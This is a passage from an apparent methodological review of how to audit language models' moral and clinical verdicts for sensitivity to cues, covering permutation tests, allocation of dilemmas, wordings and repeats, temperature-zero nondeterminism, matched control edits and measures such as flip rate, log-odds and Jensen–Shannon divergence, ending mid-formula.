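A permutation test checks whether answers to an edited prompt differ from answers to the original by more than chance would explain. Suppose a model says "wrong" in eight of ten runs when Dana sells cars and in four of ten when she is a nurse. If the job made no difference, the labels "car salesperson" and "nurse" would be interchangeable. The auditor therefore pools the 20 answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten, records the gap between the groups' shares of "wrong" answers, and repeats this thousands of times. With 12 "wrong" answers among the 20, about 17% of random splits produce a gap of 40 points or more. With only ten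 answers per version, a fall from 80% to 40% is weak evidence that the job matters.

With many dilemmas, the auditor reshuffles the answers within each dilemma separately, so that differences between dilemmas can't pass for an effect of the edit. Yang and colleagues did this for 100 medical cases, with ten answers to each version of a prompt at a temperature of 0.7. They measured the distance between the two sets of answers in each case with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and averaged it over the cases. Because this measure is unsigned, its average is above zero even when the edit has no effect. But the reshuffled answers contain the same noise, so the comparison remains fair. The p-value is

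**p = (1 + number of reshuffles with at least the observed average) / (1 + number of reshuffles)**

The added ones count the real arrangement among the possible ones, which keeps p from ever being zero.

A case with 20 identical answers adds no information to a test, because reshuffling them has no effect. In some of the tests by Yang and colleagues, only seven of the 100 cases had any dissenting answers. A test can therefore contain much less information than its number of cases suggests.

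Whether a shift is significant also depends on how noisy the model's answers are. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient could manage at home, the average divergence was about 0.02 for both the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. Only the 70B model's shift was significant, because its reshuffled answers diverged less than half as much as the 8B model's. This difference in significance does not show that the larger model reacted more strongly to gender.

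A significant permutation test shows that two prompts produce different distributions of answers, but not that the cue caused the difference. In this study, most of the effects that passed the test were no larger than those of a paraphrase.

### Dilemmas, wordings and repeats

Every repeat costs a call to the model, and the auditor could have spent that call on another dilemma or another wording. Suppose an audit has n dilemmas, puts each into m wordings, and asks each wording k times with the cue and k times without. The variance of the average signed shift is then

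**(dilemma variance + wording variance / m + sampling variance / mk) / n**

Dilemma variance is how much the cue's effect differs between dilemmas, and wording variance is how much it differs between wordings of the same dilemma. Sampling variance is the variance of the difference between one answer with the cue and one without. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

For example, suppose the dilemma variance is 0.0225 and the wording variance is 0.04 (standard deviations of 15 and 20 percentage points), and the sampling variance is 0.5, its value when both verdicts are equally likely. With 200 dilemmas, the standard errors are as follows.

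| Wordings per dilemma | Answers per wording, for each version | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.90 |
| 1 | unlimited | 1.77 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.35 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.29 |

If an auditor makes fifty calls per version of a dilemma, the standard error is 1.90 points when all the calls use one wording and 1.35 when they are split across ten. Even unlimited repeats of a single wording can't bring the error below 1.77. Asking ten wordings once each is almost as precise as asking one wording fifty times, and it takes a fifth of the calls.

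To see the best use of a fixed budget, let N be the total number of answers per version, so that N = nmk. The variance becomes

**(mk × dilemma variance + k × wording variance + sampling variance) / N**

When the total number of answers is fixed, repeats multiply two of the three variance terms and wordings multiply one. To measure a signed shift, an auditor should therefore add dilemmas first, then wordings, then repeats. Using the same 10,000 answers per version to cover 1,000 dilemmas, with ten wordings of each and one answer per wording, would reduce the standard error to 0.87 points.

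In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested this kind of reallocation on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the same number of calls to add questions first, then new prompt wordings once the questions ran out. On a safety benchmark in which models act as judges, using three judges and three prompts without repeats cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Using five prompts and eight repeats cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

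However, the variances differ a lot between tasks. Wording explained only 2.7% of the variance in Messing's MMLU scores and even less in the safety ratings, where the choice of judge mattered most. These figures are for scores, not for the shift caused by a cue, and the moral studies found much larger effects of wording. Messing recommends a small pilot that varies every factor, to show the auditor which ones contribute most to the variance before the main budget is spent.

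The formula leaves out some uses of repeats. The auditor needs some repeats to estimate the sampling variance, and the permutation test depends on them. They also matter more for certain unsigned measures. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the best allocation when the noise of individual calls enters the estimate as a square. In that case, it can be better to repeat calls even if that means testing fewer new items.

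The same paper distinguishes a random sample of items from a complete benchmark. For a claim about moral dilemmas in general, the standard error has to include the dilemma variance. If an auditor makes a claim only about the 200 dilemmas tested, the differences between dilemmas are part of the result, and the standard error leaves that variance out. In the example, this lowers the standard error from 1.90 to 1.58 points with one wording and from 1.35 to 0.84 with ten.

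### One template for every dilemma

The formula holds only if each dilemma has its own wordings. Many audits use one template throughout, such as a fixed sentence that introduces the cue or a fixed question at the end. If the template makes the model equally harsher with and without the cue, that effect cancels in the difference. But if the template strengthens or weakens the cue's effect, it does so in every dilemma, so adding dilemmas cannot remove the error.

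Suppose the average effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 2 points. For an audit with 20,000 dilemmas and one template, the formula above would give a standard error of 0.19 points, but the true standard error would be about 2 points. Using ten templates would reduce the true standard error to roughly 0.7 points. Messing found the same problem in simulations, where the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less and less often as the number of items grew, because more items narrowed the intervals but did not reduce the error from the shared prompt.

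### Reusing the random draws

Coupled sampling reduces the noise without extra calls. A program can sample a model's next token by adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each candidate's score and choosing the highest total. This gives every token exactly its normal probability while keeping the randomness separate from the model's scores. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses this to generate what a model would have written under different circumstances. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which applies the method to student essays, describes it as recording the random numbers, changing the input, and replaying the same numbers.

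If the probability of "wrong" is 70% for the car salesperson and 60% for the nurse, two independent answers disagree 46% of the time. Coupled answers disagree 10% of the time, which is the difference between the two probabilities. If the cue doesn't change the probabilities, coupled answers never disagree.

Coupling requires control over the sampling, which auditors usually have only with models they run themselves. It also works best for short answers. Once two longer replies diverge, the same random numbers apply to different texts, and the answers gradually become as unrelated as ordinary samples. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) extends coupling to comparisons between models, which share the random numbers while answering the same prompt. In an audit of cues, coupling does not remove brittleness, because a harmless rewording can also change the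 answer probabilities. Yang and colleagues therefore call it complementary to a paraphrase control.

### Temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the noise, because the answers can still vary with the load on the server. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured this variation by running a small Qwen model on text sequences one at a time and then in batches of 32. The model's top choice of token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), and never changed when they repeated the one-at-a-time run. All 62 changes occurred where the two leading tokens had almost equal scores.

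Such rare changes add up in long answers. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, just over half of 400-token answers would differ somewhere. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested a model that wrote out solutions to maths problems. Before they retrained it to make firmer choices, 53.8% of the texts differed between single and batched runs. A changed text can still give the same verdict. The risk is greatest for models that reason at length before they judge, because a one-word verdict has far fewer chances to change.

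An auditor can also miss the problem by checking the wrong prompts. With sequences of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the scores at more than half the positions, but at 512 tokens no batch size tested changed them. Higher numerical precision is more dependable. The Qwen model showed no changes with 32-bit numbers, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports near-perfect reproducibility at that precision across 12 combinations of graphics cards and batch sizes. However, 32-bit precision takes about twice the memory and computing time, and users of commercial models generally can't choose it.

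Messing points out that perfectly repeatable answers can hide how uncertain a model is. At temperature zero, a model that gives "wrong" a 51% probability and "not wrong" 49% will say "wrong" every time, and so will one that splits them 99% to 1%. A harmless edit that lowers the first model's probability of "wrong" by two points changes its verdict, while a cue that lowers the second model's from 99% to 55% does not. Test-retest agreement at temperature zero therefore doesn't show how easily an edit will change the answer.

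*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) shows how much answers can move without sampling noise. The researchers had open models assign children in an emergency department to one of five levels of urgency. They then added a line about, for example, the patient's language or insurance, although the prompt told the models to ignore such details. They turned sampling off so that they could attribute any change to the added detail.

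Before the audit, they ran each model five times on 352 unchanged cases. One small model, MedGemma-4B-PT, gave the same answer in all five runs on only 3.7% of cases despite the fixed settings, and they excluded it. GPT-OSS-120B repeated every answer exactly, so sampling noise can't explain why adding a line changed its answer 40.75% of the time. These changes went towards more urgency (20.41%) almost as often as less (20.34%). Brittleness could explain them, but the repeated runs don't measure it because the text was the same each time.

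Qwen2.5-7B also gave the same answer every time a prompt was repeated, but adding the line "Language: English" changed its answer in 19.0% of cases, compared with 25.9% for a line saying that the patient needed an interpreter. Most of the movement therefore also occurred with a detail that should hardly matter. However, the line about English mostly lowered the urgency, while the one about an interpreter mostly raised it, which is some evidence that the model reacted to the language itself.

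## Which control edits does a fair comparison need?

In the triage audit by Aljohani and colleagues, the line "Language: English" was the baseline for judging the effect of the line about an interpreter, but it also gives the model information about the patient. A line with no such content might have changed fewer answers and made the interpreter line look more important. The choice of control edit can therefore affect whether an audit finds a cue effect. To choose well, an auditor first has to work out what the cue edit changes besides the cue.

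### One cue, many versions

Every cue edit is a compound treatment because it changes both the cue and its carrier, the words that express it. Epidemiologists face the same problem when a treatment comes in several versions. Losing ten kilos may lengthen a person's life if the cause is exercise but not if it is illness. The question "what does losing ten kilos do?" has a single answer only if all versions of the treatment have the same effect. Yang and colleagues take this condition, called treatment variation irrelevance, from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele.

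For a language model, let P(x, v) be the probability of the verdict "wrong" when the cue has the value x and the text expresses it in the wording v. The condition is then

**P(x, v) = P(x, v′) for any two wordings v and v′ of the same x**

In Dana's case, "a nurse", "who works as a nurse" and "a hospital nurse" would all have to produce the same share of "wrong" verdicts. Models whose answers change with harmless rewordings don't meet this condition, so for these models the effect of Dana's job is not a single number. One wording of the two jobs might lower the share of "wrong" verdicts by 20 points and another by 5. Yang and colleagues point out that the edit is well defined, since anyone can list the tokens that changed. The list doesn't show how those tokens alter the model's reading of the whole dilemma.

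They list three solutions from the literature on causal inference. An auditor can narrow the claim until only one version is left, but a claim about replacing "a car salesperson" with "a nurse" in one particular sentence is of little use. The auditor can also vary the wording and show that the effect stays the same. If it doesn't, the auditor can still estimate an average effect over the versions. Yang and colleagues use a form of this last approach, testing whether the average movement after the cue edit exceeds the average after edits without the cue.

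### Five controls for Dana's dilemma

The five controls below differ in how closely they resemble the cue edit. The last column shows changed words as a share of the dilemma's length, which is 52 words in the original and 49 when it mentions no job.

| Version | Change to the dilemma | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cue edit | "a car salesperson" becomes "a nurse" | 2 (4%) |
| Repeated prompt | none | 0 |
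| Fixed sentence | "The following story takes place in spring." comes first | 7 (13%) |
| Matched paraphrase | "a ticket to a concert" becomes "a seat at a concert" | 2 (4%) |
| Swap in the same position | "a car salesperson" becomes "a telemarketer" | 2 (4%) |
| Opposite cues | a version without a job gains "a nurse" or "a car salesperson" | 2 (4%) or 3 (6%) |

Repeating the unchanged prompt keeps the moral question the same but rules out only sampling noise. In the 100 medical cases that Yang and colleagues tested, the effect of the edit exceeded sampling noise in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. It also exceeded the effect of a matched paraphrase in only two of those 14. Part of this drop may be due to the two tests using different statistics.

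Putting a fixed irrelevant sentence before every dilemma shows how the model reacts to extra text of any kind. The sentence is easy to add and leaves the dilemma's own words alone, but its size isn't matched to the cue edit. For the medical cases, Yang and colleagues used "A family member came with me to the appointment," which adds about ten tokens. In one 58-token case, swapping the patient's gender changes just one token, so the control is about ten times as large as the cue edit. Other edits rewrote the patient's account in uncertain language ("maybe", "I think"), and the same sentence was usually far too small a control for these. With the 8B version of Llama 3.1, the uncertain language flipped 12 percentage points more answers about managing at home than the fixed sentence did, but no more than a matched paraphrase did.

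The sentence may also be relevant to what the models were asked, which was whether the patient could manage at home and whether they should visit a clinic. It implies that the patient has someone to help and has already come to an appointment. For other datasets, Yang and colleagues chose blander sentences, such as "This profile has been viewed". A single fixed sentence is also a template in the sense of the previous section, so adding more dilemmas does not average out its peculiarities.

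A paraphrase that changes as much text as the cue edit rules out the amount of change and the general effect of rewording as explanations. But the two edits may still differ in location and style. In the MedQA test, the gender swap replaced single words wherever they occurred, while the paraphrase reworked one sentence. A model also usually writes the paraphrases and leaves traces of its own style in them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini 2.5 Flash write their edits and excluded it from the panel of judges, because a model may respond to such traces in its own text.

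Replacing a word with an equally irrelevant one also keeps the edit's position and the grammar constant. If "telemarketer" is about as disreputable as "car salesperson", replacing one with the other changes the job but not the suspected cue, Dana's apparent honesty. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, show how much such matching matters. They looked inside 14 open models for components that respond specifically to moral content. Their moral prompts came in pairs that differed by a word or so, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Each prompt ended in "is morally", for the model to complete.

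Liga and colleagues first used control pairs about things like the weather, with different endings and answer words from the moral pairs. In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) had a significantly larger effect on the answer for the moral pairs than for these controls. The average effect was 2.25 times as large. They then wrote controls about prudence, manners, taste and evidence, with the same ending and answer words as the moral pairs, and the ratio fell to 1.03. Because the ending, the answer words and the subject all changed at once, the comparison can't show which of them produced the original gap. Nevertheless, poorly matched controls can make most of a model's attention heads look specifically moral.

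The new word in a same-position swap has its own associations, which weakens the control. "Telemarketer" may suggest low pay or evening work, and the auditor would have to check that people think equally poorly of the two jobs.

The last control is a cue that points the opposite way. Blandfort and colleagues asked models which of two groups to save and added a sentence such as "I personally would prefer to save [group A]", or the same sentence with group B. The carrier is then almost identical in both versions. If one measures both shifts as changes in the probability of choosing A, relative to a prompt without the sentence, they can be split into two parts:

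**directional effect = (shift with the cue for A − shift with the cue for B) / 2**

**shared effect = (shift with the cue for A + shift with the cue for B) / 2**

Suppose the cue for A raises the share of A choices by 12 points and the cue for B lowers it by 4. The directional effect is 8 points, and both sentences share a 4-point increase. Any effect the carrier sentence has regardless of which group it names cancels out of the directional effect.

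The shared effect is harder to interpret. Blandfort and colleagues calculate essentially the same quantity on a different scale and call it steerability asymmetry, meaning that a model is easier to push towards one group than the other. GPT-5.2, for instance, favoured the young more strongly whether the user preferred the young or the old. But a shared effect could also arise if any added sentence disturbed the model's choices, for example by pulling a lopsided choice rate towards the middle. Opposite cues alone can't separate these explanations, so an auditor also needs a sentence with the same grammar that favours neither group. Blandfort and colleagues report that their shifts remained when compared with irrelevant cues of this kind.

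A good control should resemble the cue edit in everything but the cue, including the type of change. An auditor who adds a cue in a new sentence can compare it with an added irrelevant sentence, and one who swaps a word can compare that with another swap. For Dana's job, the closest control is "telemarketer", but it works only if the two jobs have matching reputations, so the auditor shouldn't rely on it alone. A paraphrase elsewhere in the story doesn't depend on that assumption. If the two controls give very different baselines, the result depends on which one is used, and the auditor should report both.

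### Matching the size of a paraphrase

Yang and colleagues tested whether the size of an edit matters by having GPT-5.2 paraphrase the 100 medical cases, changing 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 60% of the tokens. Llama 3.1 8B flipped 6% of its answers about managing at home when 5% of the tokens changed, and 14% when 60% changed. For whether the patient should visit a clinic, the rate rose from 5% to 13%. The rate stayed flat for a third question, about resources such as lab tests, but the model had answered "yes" to 99% of the unedited cases and had little room to change.

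With 100 cases, these increases are only eight extra flips on each question, so their exact size is uncertain. They are also small compared with the twelvefold increase in the amount of text changed. A mismatch of a few percentage points in edit size would probably make little difference to the baseline, but comparing a one-word swap with a full rewrite could easily hide a real effect.

The matching procedure starts with the Levenshtein distance between the original and the cue-edited version, which is the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. Dividing this distance by the number of tokens in the original gives the target. In Dana's dilemma, counting words instead of tokens, the cue edit replaces "car" with "nurse" and deletes "salesperson". Two operations on 52 words give a target of 3.8%. A control edit that changes "a ticket to"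 to "a seat at" also takes two operations, so it matches the target exactly.

Yang and colleagues calculated a separate target amount of change for each combination of case and cue edit. They then asked GPT-5.2 to reword the original text by that amount without changing its meaning. A program measured how much the text had changed and returned the figure to the model, which tried again, up to 50 times, until a paraphrase came within 0.5 percentage points of the target. If none did, the researchers used the closest attempt that did not exceed the target. In the few cases where every attempt changed the text too much, they ran a second pass in which they told the model only to replace words with synonyms. As a result, no paraphrase exceeded its target by more than 0.5 percentage points.

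For short texts, the 0.5-point tolerance requires an exact match in the number of words changed. One word is 1.9% of Dana's dilemma, so a paraphrase is within the tolerance only if it changes exactly two words. Any text with fewer than 200 tokens also needs an exact match, because one token is more than 0.5% of the total.

The procedure worked well for small edits and poorly for large ones:

| Size of the cue edit | Paraphrases | Within 0.5 points of target | Average shortfall of the rest |
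|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% of tokens | 157 | 97.5% | 1.6 points |
| 5–20% | 47 | 100% | – |
| Over 20% | 196 | 21.9% | 27.4 points |

Nearly all the paraphrases in the bottom row belong to two rewrites of the patient's style, one uncertain and the other "colorful", with exclamations and words such as "really". Half of the uncertain rewrites changed at least 57% of the tokens, and half of the colorful ones changed at least 53%. These percentages are the paraphrases' targets, and they can exceed 100% because insertions count too. The largest was 571%, for a rewrite several times as long as the original text. GPT-5.2 often ran out of ways to reword a short text that much without adding content.

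Every miss was a shortfall, so the control was milder than the edit it was meant to match. This makes a cue effect easier to find, so an overly large control can't explain why a cue edit fails to stand out, but a positive finding is less secure. Yang and colleagues found one for the colorful style, on the 8B model only, and acknowledge that the mismatch favours it. They doubt that the mismatch explains the effect, because half of the colorful paraphrases reached at least 97% of their targets and a few extreme cases account for most of the average shortfall. That is reasonable, but they could have checked it by repeating the test without the badly matched cases.

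If a paraphrase can't reach its target, the simplest fix is to make the cue edit smaller, for example by adding one "really" instead of rewriting the whole account. The auditor can also measure flip rates for harmless edits of several sizes, as in the test with five levels, and compare the cue edit's flip rate with the rate expected for a harmless edit of the same size.

Two edits with the same token count can differ in importance. Replacing "promised" with "hoped" changes one word in 52, but it removes the promise the dilemma depends on. Size is only a rough measure of how much an edit should change a model's answer, so someone still has to read the edits to check how they change the meaning.

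### Controls with a known answer

Even with a well-matched paraphrase, an audit can miss real effects or report false ones. Experimenters in other fields guard against this with a positive control, a test that should produce an effect, and a negative control, a test that should not.

For the positive control, Yang and colleagues again swapped the patient's gender but asked, "Is this patient male?" A model that reads the text has to change its answer. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 87% of cases and the 70B version in 96%, while matched paraphrases flipped 3% and 0% of answers. For the negative control, they kept this question and made the patient one year older. This flipped slightly fewer answers than the paraphrase did on the 8B model and no more on the 70B model. One of their five measures detected an effect on the 8B model (p = 0.046), but a single result this close to 0.05 is no cause for concern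 among five tests.

The positive control shows that the models registered the swapped words and that the statistics can detect an enormous effect. It is weaker evidence that the audit could detect a moderate one. The control also replaces the audit's question with one about the patient's gender. The 8B model almost always said "yes" to the question about lab tests, so even a strong cue might not have flipped any answers, and the control would not have revealed this.

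A moral audit can use positive controls to check that the model has registered an edit and that its verdict can change. After the job swap, the auditor can check the first by asking "Does Dana sell cars?" The auditor can check the second by altering something that ought to matter. For instance, Dana could tell her brother about the concert, and he could release her from the promise. If the model still answers "wrong", it has either judged the new story harshly or stopped responding to the story, and a null result for the job would mean little.

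For a negative control, the auditor could move the whole story one day later, so that the promise is for Sunday and the offer comes on Saturday. This changes two words, as many as the job swap. The auditor then runs the complete analysis, including the comparison with paraphrases, as if the weekday were the cue. An apparent effect of the weekday would suggest that the paraphrases are too mild or the statistics too lenient. One negative control isn't enough, because even a sound test at the 5% level will flag about one harmless edit in twenty. Yang and colleagues therefore also simulated many audits in which the cue had no effect. Their tests had an average false-positive rate of 4.3%, and no individual test's rate exceeded 7.5%.

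### Several wordings of the cue

The auditor has to vary the cue's wording to learn whether an effect comes from the cue or from one way of expressing it. Dana could be "a nurse", "who works as a nurse" or "a nurse at the local hospital". "Dana, who had just come off a night shift at the hospital" would be a poor addition, because it implies she is tired, which is a reason to excuse her from moving furniture. Fourie and colleagues had only one script for each profession, so they could not check this.

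In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models rate 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then showed each model an argument for a position one to six points away from its own. Most models moved less towards distant positions than towards near ones. These arguments differ from proxy cues, since a good argument is a legitimate reason to change one's mind, but the result might likewise have depended on the wording of the particular arguments in the study.

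Wang and Koch therefore had GPT-4o write five new sets of arguments for 20 of the dilemmas, and repeated the analysis on each set with four models. Distance had an effect in the same direction in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and argument set. This is good evidence that the direction didn't depend on one lucky set, but the 20 results are not independent, because all five sets cover the same dilemmas and were written by GPT-4o. The new arguments also resembled the old ones in persuasiveness. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if rewriting an argument made no difference to its rating, was 0.83. Arguments by several authors, human or machine, would have been a harder test.

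Wang and Koch also considered whether arguments for distant positions were simply worse. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate all 546 arguments for persuasiveness, clarity and fit, without showing it how far each argument was from the models' positions. When they included these ratings in the analysis, together with length and emotional tone, the estimated effect of distance changed by between 3% and 19% and kept its direction in all eight models. This kind of adjustment is useful when one can't write a control edit with exactly the right properties, but it corrects only for measured properties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the eight models tested, so its persuasiveness ratings may not be independent of the behaviour they were supposed to explain.

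Sometimes the auditor can also test part of a cue separately. Wang and Koch's prompts reminded the model of its earlier answer before presenting an argument. The reminder alone could have made the model stick to that answer or reconsider, so in some trials they gave the reminder without an argument. An auditor who introduces Dana in a sentence such as "My friend Dana is a nurse" could also test "My friend is called Dana", to see how mentioning the friendship affects the model's answer.

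Liga and colleagues varied a single word, "morally". They studied features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that a separately trained program picks out. Their figures therefore describe a model's internal states and not its verdicts, but the design carries over. They had found features that were much more active for moral than for neutral prompts, which might suggest that these features respond to moral content. The moral prompts ended in "is morally", however, and the neutral ones in phrases such as "is typically". So they exchanged the endings and measured the average activity of 91 such features in Llama 3.2 1B:

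| Content of the prompt | Ending in "morally" | Neutral ending |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

Changing a phrase's ending affected these features far more than changing its content. A phrase about the weather that ended in "morally" activated them much more than a moral phrase that ended in "typically". The researchers needed both swapped versions to separate the effect of the final word from that of the subject.

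Further variants changed the cue word or its position. The features were about four fifths as active with the synonym "ethically" as with "morally", about half as active with "socially", and about a third as active with "logically". When the prompt opened with "Morally speaking" and ended in a plain "is", they were hardly more active than without any cue. These features evidently respond to the word at the end of the prompt, most strongly if it is a moral one. An auditor who had tried only the synonym would have concluded that they respond to moral vocabulary in general and missed the role of position.

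Another result held when the cue moved to the start of the prompt. Liga and colleagues counted how many of their 14 collections of features distinguished moral pairs from pairs about other norms better than they distinguished those other norms from one another. When the prompt ended in "morally", 12 did. The count was 9 with "Morally speaking" at the start and 7 with "ethically", compared with 2 with "socially", none with "logically" and 3 without a cue. This pattern looks much more like an effect of the moral cue itself.

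Even so, a substitute adverb can itself act as a cue for something else. "Socially" made the pairs about manners stand out from the other norms in 5 of the 14 collections, which never happened with "morally", with "logically" or without a cue. Liga and colleagues conclude that part of the apparent distinction for "morally" may come from how well the word suits moral pairs, but they could not determine whether the word also brings out something specific to moral content.

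### When a control changes the moral question

One can object that every paraphrase of a moral dilemma changes its moral content. Changing "she tells her brother that she has to wait in for a plumber" to "she lets her brother think that she has to wait in for a plumber" turns a plain lie into something vaguer. Changing "promised to help" to "said she would help" weakens her obligation. A model that answered differently after these edits would be judging a different act, not showing brittleness.

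Yang and colleagues accept that their paraphrases may not preserve the meaning perfectly, and at least one of them changes it. In the original, a patient reports an occasional ache in the arms after sneezing and asks whether to worry. GPT-5.2 expanded this text to match the length of a very long colorful rewrite, adding that the ache was not "a sharp stab" and that the patient wondered whether to "consider this urgent". Both additions could reasonably influence a decision about treatment.

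A rewording that alters the dilemma is hard to detect from the models' answers. Wang and Koch had GPT-4o reword a fifth of their dilemmas twice. Depending on the model, the most likely rating was identical across all three wordings in only 50–75% of these dilemmas. This is a strict criterion, because a shift of one point on the seven-point scale counts as a change. The models still ranked the dilemmas in much the same order. But we can't tell from these figures whether the changes came from brittleness or from rewordings that had altered the dilemma.

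So people have to read the edits. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's two reviewers, who found the central conflict intact in all 100 edited posts, also checked whether the text was still coherent and whether anything other than the intended feature had changed. They judged that 94% passed every check. The faults were minor, such as a shift in tone, an awkwardly placed sentence or a detail that did not fit. But a shift in tone would not be minor in an audit of tone, because the control edit would then change the cue it is supposed to leave alone.

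A check that finds no failures in 100 edits also can't rule out failures in the rest. If 3% of all edits had changed the moral question, a random sample of 100 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had nearly 30,000 edited posts, so several hundred could have changed the question without the reviewers seeing one. Those failures would not explain most of the 7.5% of verdicts that flipped after small edits, but they could matter in an audit meant to detect an excess of one or two percentage points.

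Liga and colleagues used a stricter check. Five annotators rated 242 pairs of phrases without knowing each pair's intended category or what the researchers expected to find. They said which version was better and whether the difference was a matter of morality, prudence, manners, taste or evidence. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four annotators chose the intended version, at least four saw the intended type of standard, and the pair's moral ratings were suitably high or low. They set this rule before collecting any ratings. It removed 15 pairs, about 6%, mostly because a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one.

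They also kept the models' results out of the selection. This matters for control edits too, because an auditor who discards a paraphrase after seeing that it flipped many verdicts will lower the baseline and make the cue look stronger. Language models would be cheaper annotators, but when Liga and colleagues compared three of them with their human annotators, the models were more lenient and would have kept some pairs that people rejected.

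Some changes in meaning will get through any check. For measures that ignore direction, such as the flip rate, they tend to make an audit conservative, as Yang and colleagues argue. In a simplified form, the reasoning is:

**movement after the cue edit = effect of the cue + effect of editing**

**movement after the control = effect of editing + effect of altered meaning**

**difference = effect of the cue − effect of altered meaning**

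When a control edit alters the prompt's meaning, some verdicts change because of the new meaning. This raises the baseline that the cue's effect has to exceed, so the finding is stronger if the effect still exceeds it.

This protection doesn't cover the signed shift. Suppose the job swap has no effect, but the paraphrases tend to soften Dana's lie and lower the share of "wrong" verdicts by 5 points. Subtracting the control's shift from the cue edit's gives 0 − (−5) = 5 points, so the auditor would report that the model judges nurses more harshly. For this measure, the auditor needs paraphrases whose errors don't all shift verdicts in the same direction. Using several writers can help, as can having raters judge Dana in both versions without knowing which is the original.

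A conservative comparison is also an advantage only when the auditor is trying to show that a cue matters. Careless paraphrases raise the baseline, so a developer could use them to make its model appear to ignore a cue. Controls that are too small have the opposite effect, and both faults can occur in the same text. The paraphrase of the sneezing patient's account was too mild because it changed 142 tokens where the cue edit had changed 222. It was also too strong because it introduced the question of urgency, and nobody can say which error was larger.

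## How should the size of a cue's effect be estimated?

Even with good control edits, an audit's result can depend on how the auditor measures change. In a hypothetical audit of 200 dilemmas like Dana's, a model judges each version once as "wrong" or "not wrong". The cue edit changes a car salesperson to a nurse, and the control edit is a matched paraphrase.

| Edit | Flips to "not wrong" | Flips to "wrong" | Flip rate | Signed shift towards "not wrong" |
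|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 23 | 7 | 30/200 = 15% | (23 − 7)/200 = 8 points |
| Paraphrase | 14 | 12 | 26/200 = 13% | (14 − 12)/200 = 1 point |

The nurse edit flips only 2 percentage points more verdicts than the paraphrase, but most of its flips go towards "not wrong", while the paraphrase's flips are split almost evenly between the two directions. The signed shift towards "not wrong" is 8 points for the nurse edit and 1 point for the paraphrase. The excess effect is therefore 7 points, so the model may well be judging nurses more leniently.

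The signed shift has the opposite weakness, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. An auditor who suspects that a cue pushes judgments in a particular direction should use the signed shift as the main measure and report the flip rate beside it.

### Changes that leave the verdict alone

With one verdict per dilemma, neither measure detects a drop in confidence that leaves the model's most likely verdict unchanged, such as a fall in the probability of "wrong" from 95% to 85%. To detect it, an auditor has to estimate the probability from repeated answers or read it directly from the model. The signed shift is then the average change in probability, which is 10 points in this example.

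A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 89% to 99% are both 10 percentage points, although the second nearly eliminates the other verdict. Log-odds distinguish the two. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. The first rise is a shift of 0.4 in log-odds, and the second is a shift of 2.5.

At 0% or 100%, log-odds are infinite, so a model that gives the same verdict in every run would make the shift impossible to calculate. Blandfort and colleagues therefore add 0.5 to each count, which statisticians call the Haldane–Anscombe correction:

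**log-odds = log[(number of "wrong" + 0.5) / (number of "not wrong" + 0.5)]**

If a model's verdict is "wrong" in 20 of 20 runs before an edit and in 17 of 20 after it, the corrected log-odds fall from 3.7 to 1.6, a shift of −2.1. With 200 of 200 runs before and 170 of 200 after, the proportions are the same but the shift is −4.3. When one verdict never occurs, the shift depends heavily on the number of runs, so the cue edit and the control edit need the same number.

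The order of averaging also matters. Suppose a cue raises the log-odds of "wrong" by 1 in each of two dilemmas, where the probabilities were 10% and 90%. They become 23% and 96%, so the average probability rises from 50% to 60%, a shift of only 0.4 in log-odds. An auditor who pools the answers before calculating the shift will therefore report a smaller effect than one who calculates a shift for each dilemma and then averages the shifts.

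For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, let P be the verdict probabilities before an edit, Q those after it and M the average of the two. With the sums running over the possible verdicts, the formula is

**JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)**

The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the model switches from certainty about one verdict to certainty about another. A change between 95% and 85% gives 0.021 in either direction. A change from 50% to 60% gives only 0.007, because the divergence, like log-odds, gives more weight to changes near certainty. It also handles five verdicts as easily as two, which is useful for Reddit posts. However, its values are hard to interpret, and few readers could say whether 0.02 is worrying.

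Some cues can go in two opposite directions. Half the dilemmas might start with a car salesperson who becomes a nurse, and the other half with a nurse who becomes a car salesperson. For such designs, Yang and colleagues use a regression:

**Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ**

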